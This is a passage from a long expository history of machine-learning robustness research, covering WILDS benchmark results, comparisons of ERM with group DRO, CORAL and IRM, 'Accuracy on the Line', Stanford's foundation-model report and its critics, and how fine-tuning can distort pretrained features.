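| FMoW | Classify land use from satellite images | Years and regions | Both | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Countries, urban or rural | Both | Correlation with surveys, lower of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
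| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | Reviewers | Both | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | Complete Python code | Code repositories | Both | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

The gaps can't be ranked against each other because the metrics differ. Each metric reflects what the system's users would need. For example, ERM predicts the star rating of an Amazon review correctly 71.9% of the time on average, but its accuracy is 53.8% or lower for one reviewer in ten.

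On the satellite images, the shift over time and the differences between regions made each other worse. For pictures taken before 2013, ERM's accuracy on Africa was 69.1%, higher than on Asia, Europe or the Americas. For pictures from 2016 onwards, it fell to 32.3%, while accuracy on every other region stayed above 55%. A developer who compared the regions only on older pictures would have had no warning that the model would do worst on Africa.

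### Cameras, hospitals and comments

Ecologists monitor wildlife with cameras triggered by heat or movement, and they use models to sort the photographs by species. iWildCam contains 203,029 photographs from 323 such cameras around the world. The training set uses 243 of the cameras and the test set uses 48 others. The photographs are divided into 182 classes, including "empty", which covers about a third of them. Each camera has a fixed background and its own mix of species, so a model may learn which species to expect at each location instead of what each species looks like.

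The main metric is macro F1. For a single species, F1 combines precision (the share of photographs the model labels as that species that really show it) with recall (the share of photographs of that species that the model finds). Macro F1 is the plain average over all species, so a rare cat counts as much as a common turkey. Average accuracy fell only from 75.7% on familiar cameras to 71.6% on new ones, while macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0. Rare species barely affect average accuracy, but they are often the ones conservationists most need to track.

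The score also depends on which new cameras the model is tested on. Koh and colleagues used a second set of unfamiliar cameras to choose settings. On that set, macro F1 was 37.4, higher than on the test cameras, but average accuracy was lower, at 62.7%. The two sets contain different animals and different proportions of empty pictures.

Camelyon17 is much narrower, with 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The researchers cut the slides into about 450,000 small patches, half of them with tumour tissue. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data, and the fifth the test data. They chose the fifth because its slides looked the most different from the rest. They then trained the same network ten times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the network's starting values and the order of the examples. Accuracy averaged 84.9% at the validation hospital,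 with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, and 70.3% at the test hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

Some networks worked reasonably well at the fifth hospital and others did not, but their results on the training and validation data gave no reliable way to tell them apart. Someone training a single model for a new hospital could end up with either kind. The 15-point difference between two hospitals, both absent from training, is also a reason not to draw broad conclusions from a test at only one.

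CivilComments, which HELM later reused, consists of about 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers judged whether each comment was toxic, and others marked whether it mentioned any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Koh and colleagues split the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic ones, which gives 16 groups, and score a model by its lowest accuracy on any of them.

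If the groups had been based only on the eight identities, a model could have had the same accuracy on two of them while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing abuse in comments about the other. One of the paper's models, trained with group DRO, made errors of this kind. It wrongly flagged about 28% of the harmless comments that mentioned Black people, but only 7% of those that mentioned Christians. It missed about 20% of the toxic comments that mentioned Black people and 31% of those that mentioned Christians.

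The 16 groups overlap, since a comment can mention several identities, and they leave out comments that mention none. Overall accuracy can therefore fall below the worst-group score, which cannot happen with the four groups in Waterbirds. ERM's accuracy was 92.2% on average and 57.4% on toxic comments that mentioned "other religions". That group has only 520 comments in the test set, so the worst-group score varies considerably from run to run.

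### Telling a shift from a harder test

A model may do worse on new data because the data are unfamiliar or because the task is harder there. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, for instance, and crowded heads of wheat are hard to tell apart even for a model that has seen plenty of them. Write A(P→Q) for the accuracy of a model trained on distribution P and tested on distribution Q. Researchers usually report the gap on the left of this equation:

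A(train→train) − A(train→test) = [A(train→train) − A(test→test)] + [A(test→test) − A(train→test)]

The first bracket on the right is the difference in difficulty, and the second is the effect of the shift. Measuring the second requires a model trained on data from the test distribution, but there is seldom enough of that data. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced part of the training set with an equal amount of test-distribution data and tested on the rest of that data. This probably understates the effect of the shift, because the model has to fit both distributions at once.

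For wheat, the usual comparison gives an accuracy of 77.1% on familiar fields and 51.2% on new ones, a gap of almost 26 points. Accuracy on the new fields was 63.3% when the training data included images from them and 49.6% when it didn't. So only about 14 of the 26 points come from the shift, and roughly half of the gap exists because the new fields are harder. On the satellite images, the same control reduced the gap in worst-region accuracy from 26 points to about 16.

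Only four of the ten gaps in the table (RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW and PovertyMap) include this control. For iWildCam and Py150, the researchers divided hundreds or thousands of domains at random, so the test domains should be about as hard as the training ones. As a small extra check on Camelyon17, they moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that the main problem was the model's unfamiliarity with that hospital's slides.

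CivilComments has the largest gap, at 36 points, and the weakest control. Its "in-distribution" score is the average over all comments, and the groups are too small to train a separate model on each. Some of the gap may come from comments that are harder to judge, for example because the crowdworkers disagreed about them.

### Real shifts that did little harm

Koh and colleagues also examined several real-world shifts that they left out of the benchmark. They trained a model on driving scenes from New York to recognize which of nine kinds of object, such as buses or traffic lights, were present. Its accuracy was 87.9% in New York and 86.9% in California. Another model, trained on a mixture of day and night scenes, did slightly better on non-daytime scenes (89.7%) than on the mixture (87.1%). Earlier studies had found real drops in performance at night on harder tasks, such as drawing a box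 around each car, whereas a model may only need to detect tail lights to report that a car is present.

Shifts over time also hurt accuracy on product reviews less than one might expect. A model trained on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 predicted 76.0% of star ratings correctly for 2014 to 2018, and a model trained on reviews from the later period did at most 1.1 points better in any year. The effect of shifts between product categories varied by category, and a model trained on four categories did slightly better on new ones than a model trained only on books.

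In records of police stops in New York, distribution shift did not cause the large differences in performance between racial groups. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. With the threshold set to find 60% of all weapons, 36% of the White pedestrians whom the model flagged had a weapon, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged. A model trained only on stops of Black pedestrians did no better for them (13.1%). Black and Hispanic people made up more than 90% of the stops, so the model had plenty of data about them. The researchers, who state that they oppose the stop-and-frisk policy, suggest that biased policing may have made the data noisier for these groups. Group DRO is unlikely to help with that, because it can only give a group more weight in training, and even training on Black pedestrians alone did not improve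 the results for them.

WILDS also left out a dataset on where proteins bind to DNA. For one protein, average precision was 68.3 on cell types seen in training and 45.0 on liver cells, but even a model trained on liver data reached only 57.6 on liver cells. Averaged over different test cell types, the gap for this protein was no longer statistically significant.

WILDS included only datasets where models trained with ERM performed much worse under the shift. Its ten gaps therefore can't show how often real shifts cause a large drop, or how large the drop usually is.

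WILDS also leaves out some of the group's earlier concerns. One is feedback, where a model's errors change the data it later receives, as when badly served users leave an autocomplete service. Koh and colleagues mention this case but exclude it because they only consider data that don't depend on the model. Another is identifying when a model is likely to be wrong, the second aim in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Koh and colleagues suggest in an appendix that others could use the datasets to study models that abstain when uncertain and pass the case to a pathologist or a moderator. But the official scores don't reward abstaining, and there was already evidence that abstaining can lower accuracy on minority groups when classifying toxic comments.

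### How the robust methods compared with ERM

Koh and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO and two methods meant to make a network treat all domains alike. Both methods add a penalty to the average loss, and the developer chooses the penalty's weight, λ. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's last-layer features. If these statistics are similar for two hospitals, the network has presumably stopped encoding the stain. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalizes features if the best linear classifier built on them differs from domain to domain. For example, it would penalize a background that indicates one species at one camera and another species elsewhere.

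| Out-of-distribution score | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
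| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Outside CivilComments, only CORAL on iWildCam improved on ERM, by 1.8 points. Group DRO did worse than ERM on all nine other datasets. On Camelyon17, it minimizes the highest loss among the three training hospitals, which doesn't guarantee a low loss at a fourth or fifth. For CORAL and IRM on the same dataset, the best penalty weight λ was the smallest one tried, so a larger penalty apparently hurt performance.

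Even on CivilComments, much simpler training did nearly as well as group DRO. Toxic comments are a minority, and models trained with ERM predict toxicity too rarely. Training on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, without using the identities, raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2%. Group DRO with groups based on toxicity and mentions of Black people reached 70.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs. A version with 512 groups, one for every combination of toxicity and the eight identities, did about as well. CORAL and IRM also used balanced sampling, which accounts for their gains. Idrissi and colleagues later reported similar results for data balancing.

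The comparison somewhat favors ERM. The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate for ERM and reused them for the other methods, tuning only λ for CORAL and IRM and leaving group DRO's step size at its default. More tuning might have narrowed some of the differences, though probably not the one on RxRx1, where ERM scored 29.9 and IRM 8.2. The researchers suspected that their estimate of IRM's penalty was unreliable for small domains.

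Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two researchers at Facebook, had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Papers on domain generalization used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings, which made their results hard to compare. The two researchers built a common testbed, DomainBed, with seven datasets and nine algorithms, and found that carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art on all seven datasets. DomainBed includes the kind of cartoon-to-photograph shift that WILDS avoids, so the disappointing results aren't limited to the kinds of shift in WILDS.

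Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. By definition, the developer has no data from the domain where the model will be used, so the rule has to rely on other data. On DomainBed, choosing settings with data from the training domains gave better out-of-distribution accuracy than choosing them with data from a separate domain. On WILDS, a separate domain worked as well or better. It gave 70.3% instead of 65.8% on Camelyon17 and 31.0 instead of 29.8 on iWildCam, and made almost no difference on four other datasets. Koh and colleagues suggest that this is because WILDS has many more domains, which are more alike than cartoons and photographs are.

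*Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports that minor changes to the training settings raised the ERM baseline in WILDS by a relatively large margin, mainly on the satellite images. On iWildCam, scores on the validation cameras correlated only weakly with scores on the test cameras, which makes it hard to tell whether a new method is better. A gain of a few points on either dataset may therefore reflect better tuning or luck.

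### Unlabelled data from the new domains

A developer often has pictures from a new hospital or camera long before anyone has labelled them. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, December 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets, making each 3 to 13 times larger, and left the labelled data and metrics unchanged. Camelyon17 gained about three million patches, including 600,030 from the test hospital, none of them used for testing. iWildCam gained 819,120 photographs from 3,215 more cameras. The other two datasets gained no unlabelled examples. In code completion the next piece of code is the label, so unlabelled data don't exist, and for the genetic treatments they aren't usually available.

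They tested three families of methods:

- Domain-invariant methods, such as CORAL, push the features of labelled and unlabelled examples to look alike.
- Self-training has a model label the new examples itself and then learn from its own guesses.
- Self-supervised pretraining uses the unlabelled examples for pretraining, before fine-tuning on the labelled ones.

All three had worked well in earlier research on shifts such as photographs to sketches, or handwritten digits to street signs. On WILDS, many of the methods failed to beat ERM despite the extra data. The only clear successes were on Camelyon17 and the land-use images, with methods that relied heavily on data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, such as recoloured or cropped ones. Augmentation is less developed for text and molecules, and the methods didn't help there. They also didn't help with estimating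 wealth or locating wheat, the two image tasks that don't involve classification. Further pretraining of a language model on unlabelled reviews and comments didn't improve results either, although it had in earlier work on other text.

This tests the idea more strictly than the original WILDS did, because on several datasets the methods could train on data from the domain they would be tested on. Sagawa and colleagues call for better augmentation outside images and more realistic ways of choosing settings. They don't attribute the poor results to the amount of data or to any single method.

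*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested a more modest use for unlabelled data, estimating how badly a model is doing. *ODP Bench* (2025) compares several methods that attempt this and finds that most do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. The same contrast led to WILDS, and it means that a developer may be unable to tell from unlabelled data whether a model is failing at a new site.

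### What leads the leaderboards

In July 2021, the Stanford AI Lab blog listed Fish as the leader on several WILDS datasets. Fish is a training algorithm similar in spirit to CORAL, but it tries to align the gradients from different domains, which are the directions in which each domain's data would change the model. Other kinds of entries have since overtaken it.

Large pretrained models score highest on iWildCam. *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, Wizwand's third-party table of published results, lists a top score of 46.0 for FLYP, which fine-tunes a large vision transformer with the same objective used to pretrain it on pairs of images and captions. Model Soups, which averages the parameters of several fine-tuned models, follows with 43.3. Plain ERM with a large vision transformer reaches 41.4, about ten points above the original baseline. The best entry based on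 CORAL scores 34.6. The choice of starting model thus made a larger difference than any special training objective, though the original baseline also used a pretrained network, a smaller one trained on ImageNet photographs.

Camelyon17 has a different pattern. A method with a self-supervised vision transformer is first on Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* leaderboard, at 95.4%. But ContriMix, which generates training images with altered staining, is close behind at 94.6%, and ERM with augmentation designed for this dataset reaches 92.1%. General-purpose methods score far lower, with an improved version of Fish at 76.2%. Wizwand lists the same modest type of network for all the leading entries as for the 2020 baseline. Knowing that the stain was the problem and varying it in training helped most on this dataset. This is practical for pathology, but someone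 must first identify the cause of the shift, just as group DRO requires someone to name the groups.

These scores are fairly old. The newest leading entries date from 2022 for iWildCam and 2024 for Camelyon17, and the official WILDS site still presents version 2.0 as its update. The third-party tables also mix entries that the WILDS rules separate. The main leaderboard is for methods that use the standard network and no outside data, and Koh and colleagues set up another for larger models and extra pretraining. On Camelyon17, the track for general-purpose methods also bans pretrained networks and changes to the images' colours.

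Pretraining makes it harder to say what counts as an unseen domain. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn that even standard pretraining on ImageNet may leak information about the test domains, because the model may already have learned from similar images. A high score may then reflect that exposure more than an ability to handle unfamiliar domains. This matters to researchers studying generalization, but hardly matters to a wildlife agency as long as the model works on its cameras.

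The tables also don't show whether the gap has closed. FLYP scored 46.0 on new cameras, close to the 2020 baseline's 47.0 on familiar ones, but a larger model probably does better on familiar cameras too. In earlier studies, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy often rose together across many kinds of model. Koh and colleagues therefore asked developers to report both scores, so readers could distinguish a model that loses less under shift from one that is better everywhere.

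## The foundation-model report and the case for pretraining, 2021 to 2022

In July 2021 several WILDS researchers, with others from Berkeley and elsewhere, measured how closely out-of-distribution accuracy follows in-distribution accuracy. The relationship was often very close, though pretraining on other data sometimes changed it. A month later Stanford opened a research center for large pretrained models.

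### When one accuracy predicts the other

For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. For each shift, they plotted many models' accuracy on the shifted distribution against their accuracy on the training distribution. They rescaled both axes with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 98% becomes 2.

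On this scale the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, other researchers had collected a second test set in much the same way as the first. A line accounted for 99.5% of the variation in scores on the second set among 1,060 models. For the satellite images from WILDS, the figure was 98.4% among 162 models. Changing the size of the network, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but not off it. The line usually ran below the diagonal where the two scores are equal, so the models still lost accuracy, but by a predictable amount.

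Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why this might happen. Two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier chosen without any information about that direction,

Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy)

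In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever the classifier measures, so the push has little effect, and the approximation error shrinks as 1/√d. If α/γ is 0.7, accuracy falls from 95% to about 87.5%, or from 99% to about 95%.

Where such a line holds, the model that does best on familiar data also does best on the new data. A method meant to add robustness should therefore lift a model above the line, a gain researchers call effective robustness. Earlier studies had found no such gain from distributionally robust optimization, adversarial training or data augmentation on the satellite images and two ImageNet test sets.

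The line has exceptions. On Camelyon17, the tumour slides, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Neither averaging over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation, but strong data augmentation reduced it. For CIFAR-10 images with random noise added to each pixel, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. This rose to 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images themselves, as the mathematical model predicts. Attacks designed to fool a particular model also break the pattern, because the attacker chooses the direction of the shift based on that model.

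Spurious correlations can also break the linear trend. On CelebA, for example, the larger networks did better on average but worse on the worst group. Developers most need predictions for the hospitals or groups where a spurious correlation makes a model do badly, so the cases that follow the trend offer limited reassurance.

Models pretrained on ImageNet scored higher than models trained from scratch on both familiar and new data. On the satellite images, the two groups fell on the same line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data, but on iWildCam the pretrained models followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which could help with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead. Their mathematical model allows pretraining data to contain information about the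 direction of the shift that the task's own training data lack.

Later research used this pattern and found its limits. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer on familiar data and on shifted data. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement tends to follow a similar one. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so a developer could estimate accuracy at a new site without labelling its data, provided accuracy follows a line there, unlike on Camelyon17. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that the correlation can become negative when the training data contain wrong labels and the inputs have many nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the answer. The model with the best in-distribution score would then tend to do worse on the new data.

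### The center and its report

On 18 August 2021 the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) announced the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), with Liang as director and more than 175 researchers from over ten departments. Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021) explains that industry held most of the expertise and computing power needed to train foundation models, and often didn't release the data or code. The center planned to build open tools for training and evaluating models so that more people could criticize and improve them. It also wanted to build its own models.

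Its first product was *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report of more than 200 pages by over 100 Stanford researchers. The report organizes its argument around two ideas, emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that abilities arise from training without anyone building them in. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters, could take on a new task from a written prompt, which its developers had neither trained it to do nor expected. Homogenization means that many applications share the same few models. By 2021, almost all the best language systems were adaptations of a handful of models such as BERT. Everything built on one of these models inherits both its improvements and its flaws.

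### Which shifts pretraining was expected to help with

Sang Michael Xie, Ananya Kumar, Rohan Taori, Tony Lee, Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh and Tatsunori Hashimoto wrote the chapter on distribution shift. Xie, Lee, Sagawa and Koh had worked on WILDS, and Hashimoto had led the 2018 study of autocomplete users. The chapter adds a pretraining distribution to the usual training and test distributions. For example, a developer might pretrain a model on unlabelled satellite images from the whole world, fine-tune it to estimate poverty with labelled examples from Nigeria, and use it in Malawi, where labels are scarce. Malawi is out-of-distribution relative to the fine-tuning data, but the model may have been pretrained on images of it. Part of the benefit of pretraining may therefore come from covering places that the fine-tuning data leaves out.

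Their main evidence was CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with text. CLIP and a standard image network both classified 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly. CLIP's accuracy was 6 points higher on a newly collected version of the test set and 35 points higher on sketches of the same kinds of object. Since the two models were equally accurate on ImageNet, better in-distribution accuracy can't explain the difference. Invariant risk minimization, adversarial training and larger models had made little difference on such tests.

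The seven also cite studies in which pretraining helped with corrupted images, wrong labels, changes in class frequency, satellite images of new regions, and text on new topics. Training on several languages improved results on language pairs that did not appear together in the training data. They call foundation models "a particularly promising approach to robustness" but expect two kinds of problem to persist.

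One problem was spurious correlations: a model may recognize cows by the grass around them, or skin disease by a surgeon's pen marks. Broad pretraining can help if it includes counterexamples, and earlier experiments had found that pretrained language models learn quickly from a few of these. But pretraining can also add spurious patterns, such as associations between demographic groups and stereotypes. The seven cite the 2020 work on overparameterization and state that larger models alone won't solve the problem.

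The other was extrapolation, including changes over time. Language models couldn't keep up with new facts or changes in usage without retraining. CLIP did much worse on satellite images when used without fine-tuning, and ImageNet pretraining gave large models little help with medical scans. The chapter treats the question of which shifts foundation models can handle as a major open problem, which is a more careful position than a general claim that scale will fix robustness.

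They proposed five lines of research:

- Find out why pretraining helps, for example by measuring whether it brings a model's representations of different domains closer together.
- Find kinds of data augmentation that help across many tasks. Training on rotated pictures, for instance, helps only where orientation doesn't matter.
- Use information that comes with the data, such as a satellite picture's location or the tags on a web page, as part of pretraining.
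- Work out when to pretrain on diverse data and when to specialize, since further pretraining on satellite images or specialist text can improve results in those fields.
- Design methods of adaptation that preserve what pretraining has learned, and test how existing methods for distribution shift work with pretrained models.

The list includes domain generalization methods but omits group DRO and worst-group accuracy without explanation, although Sagawa and Hashimoto had developed much of that work. The chapter also doesn't discuss whether a model can recognize its own likely errors, the second aim in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The security chapter covers resistance to deliberate attacks and reports little gain from scale. CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a paper label reading "iPod" on it.

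### Robustness in evaluation and in AI safety

The evaluation chapter, by Rishi Bommasani, Kawin Ethayarajh and Omar Khattab, treats robustness as one criterion to report alongside accuracy, fairness, efficiency and environmental impact. It cites WILDS as an example of a benchmark that covers more than accuracy. Users value these criteria differently, so the chapter recommends leaderboards that let them change how much each criterion counts. HELM developed this broad approach in 2022.

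The chapter also explains why robustness is harder to attribute to a foundation model than to a single-purpose classifier. Developers have to adapt a foundation model before they can test it on most tasks, so a good score may come from the model or from the adaptation. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend recording the data used for adaptation, including any used to choose the method, and the access to the model that the method requires. Prompting requires only the ability to send text to the model, while fine-tuning requires access to its gradients. They also hope that models that learn from a few examples will make smaller and more varied test sets practical. But they don't specify which shifts an evaluation should include, or what the reference distribution should be when the pretraining data are private.

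Alex Tamkin, Geoff Keeling, Jack Ryan and Sydney von Arx, who wrote the chapter on AI safety and alignment, argue that robustness matters because failures could be catastrophic, such as an accidental discharge of weapons, damage to energy supplies or the collapse of an economy that depends on one model. They particularly worry about correlated failures. If a system and its safety check each fail on 1% of unusual inputs, and the failures are independent, both fail on one input in 10,000. If they instead use the same foundation model and fail on the same inputs, both fail on one in 100, and the check catches none of the system's failures.

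*Concrete Problems* had warned that a trained safety check could fail on the same unfamiliar input as the main system. Homogenization extends this danger across companies and industries. An average over separate tasks can miss this risk because the harm depends on which failures happen together. The safety chapter describes its large-scale risks as more speculative than those in the robustness chapter and doesn't estimate their likelihood. It calls for research to characterize and forecast the models' capabilities and risks, but it doesn't propose a test for correlated failures.

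Different parts of the report thus treat robustness as a research problem and a criterion for evaluation, and its failure as a possible source of disaster. The center's founding announcement lists evaluation, theory, data and training among its technical subjects, but not robustness. Stanford CRFM's present description of its technical work doesn't list it either. Such short lists are weak evidence of what researchers study, but they show that evaluation had become the more visible heading.

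### The dispute over the word "foundation"

The center invited discussion at a workshop on 23 and 24 August, where the Berkeley computer-vision researcher Jitendra Malik called the models "castles in the air". In *Response on "Foundation Models"* (Malik, 2021), he says he likes training a general model and then fine-tuning it, as his own group did for object detection in 2014. He objects to the suggestion that language models could be a template for all AI research, because he thinks wider intelligence also requires perception and action in the physical world. He argues that technology companies have good reason to invest in language models, but that universities should explore many approaches because researchers tend to put too much into whatever currently works.

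Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, argue that a foundation has to be reliable, as an operating system is for the programs that run on it. In GPT-3's continuation of a story about someone who drank cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it, the drinker was dead. BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". Marcus and Davis object that the report assumes such problems will be solved without explaining how, and that it ignores what software engineering could contribute to robustness. They also quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who asked what scientific principle would let these models overcome the known limits of learning from data alone.

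Marcus and Davis's criticism of the report's optimism is fairer for some of the application chapters than for the chapter on distribution shift, which predicts that spurious correlations and changes over time will remain difficult. The chapter on computer systems, at least in its 2022 revision, also discusses equivalents of unit tests and monitoring while a model runs. Some of their examples have dated, such as the complaint that the models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to consult a database. Pearl's question bears more directly on distribution shift, because if a pattern holds throughout the training data, more of the same data can't show that it will fail elsewhere.

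Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, agrees that emergence and homogenization are the two main themes, but thinks the report didn't follow them to their logical conclusions. Other critics objected that the name was good publicity, or that the center's size would draw attention and support away from other research.

Bommasani and Liang answered critics in Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021). They had chosen "foundation" instead of "foundational" because a foundation is unfinished and can be shaky, whereas "foundational" suggests basic principles. They denied that the models were the foundation of AI. They considered "language model" too narrow, since the models also handle images, proteins and other data. They agreed with Malik that grounding is important and pointed to models trained on images and video. They also conceded that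 a new name might obscure earlier criticism of language models, but thought it made that criticism more important, because so many applications would inherit the flaws. Their reply to the objection about resources was weaker than their reply about the name, because they believed that the center need not displace other research but offered no evidence that it wouldn't.

### How fine-tuning can undo the benefit

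The chapter on distribution shift raised the question of how adaptation methods affect robustness. In February 2022 Ananya Kumar, one of the chapter's contributors, and four Stanford colleagues, including Liang, gave a partial answer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the network's last layer, or "head". Fine-tuning usually gives better in-distribution accuracy because it can adjust the pretrained features to the task, but they found that it can also make those features less useful for unfamiliar inputs.

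Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is y = x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has produced the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂. The head multiplies this feature by a number v, which starts at 0. In every training example, x₂ is 0. Linear probing changes only v, raising it to 1, and the model is then correct for all inputs. Fine-tuning changes v and the feature at the same time. Because x₂ is always 0 in training, its coefficient in the feature has zero gradient and stays at 1. The coefficient of x₁ grows to about 1.27, while v rises to only 0.79. Their product is 1, which fits the training data perfectly. But the model now predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂, so it underestimates the contribution of x₂ by 21%.

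Gradient descent changes a linear network's features only in directions present in the training inputs. The head adjusts to these changed features and no longer suits the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a randomly chosen initial head and good enough pretrained features, fine-tuning has some out-of-distribution error at every point in training, so stopping early can't remove it. As the pretrained features approach the ideal, linear probing's out-of-distribution error becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. The proof covers two-layer linear networks and shifts that include directions absent from the training data.

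The remedy is to train the head first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, v would start at 1 and the training error at zero, so fine-tuning would change nothing. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning can still improve them, but they need to change less if the head is already good. Other researchers had used this two-step method, though not to improve robustness. Training the head takes little compute, so the whole method takes about as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

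Kumar and colleagues tested the three methods on ten shifts, choosing the settings by in-distribution accuracy. Average in-distribution accuracy was 85.1% for fine-tuning, 82.9% for linear probing and 85.7% for the two-step method. The table gives accuracy on six of the shifted test sets and the average for all ten.

| Out-of-distribution accuracy (%) | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Head first, then fine-tuning |
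|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a second test set made in the same way | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL, a different image collection | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Living-17: some species of an animal to others | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Entity-30: some types of a broad category to others | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| DomainNet: sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW: North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
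| Average of all ten shifts | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were test sets built to closely resemble the original data. The advantage was 24 points on DomainNet, about 18 on two ImageNet variants, and no more than 6 on the other five. On DomainNet, linear probing also did better in-distribution, perhaps because the training set had only about 20,000 examples, so that result isn't a clear case of a trade-off. The two-step method still left a gap on the satellite images, where it scored 51.8% in North America and 36.8% in Africa and Europe.

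Further tests partly supported the explanation. Fine-tuning averaged less than linear probing, 61.3% to 67.1%, even when the researchers used out-of-distribution data to decide when to stop training. When they used an older pretrained model with worse features on Living-17, fine-tuning did better, 71% to 66%, as their theory allows. Fine-tuning moved each image's features by an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar species and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.0011 and 0.0009 for the two-step method. In the linear theory, features in directions absent from training don't change at all. The features of unfamiliar species did change less than those of familiar ones in the real network, but only slightly, so the mechanism probably explains only part of what happens in a deep network.

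These results also qualify *Accuracy on the Line*. Fine-tuning scored higher on average on familiar data but lower on shifted data, so a developer who compared the two methods only on familiar data would usually have picked the less robust one. Miller and colleagues had found their linear relation mostly among models trained on the task's own data, and had warned that pretraining could change it. The way a developer adapts a pretrained model evidently affects the relation too.

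The July 2022 revision of the foundation-model report cites Kumar's result but adds that nobody yet understood in general why freezing parameters helps. Full fine-tuning doesn't always do lasting damage. In April 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues showed that retraining the last layer could repair networks fine-tuned on Waterbirds. The two leading methods on the iWildCam leaderboard, FLYP and Model Soups, both rely on fine-tuning, which is also evidence against a general rule of keeping the pretrained network unchanged.

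Prompting changes no parameters, so it can't distort the features and avoids the problem that Kumar and colleagues identified. But it leaves no task-specific training set to compare new cases with, so HELM had to measure robustness without one.

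## How HELM measured robustness in 2022

The Center for Research on Foundation Models released HELM in November 2022. Most earlier benchmarks for language models were collections of datasets, each scored for accuracy. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) listed the uses people might have for a language model and the properties they might want it to have. They chose some of each and measured almost every chosen property on almost every chosen use. Robustness was one of the seven properties, but in HELM it mostly meant performing well despite typos and odd spacing, whereas in WILDS it had meant performing well on data from a new hospital or reviewer.

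### Scenarios, prompts and metrics

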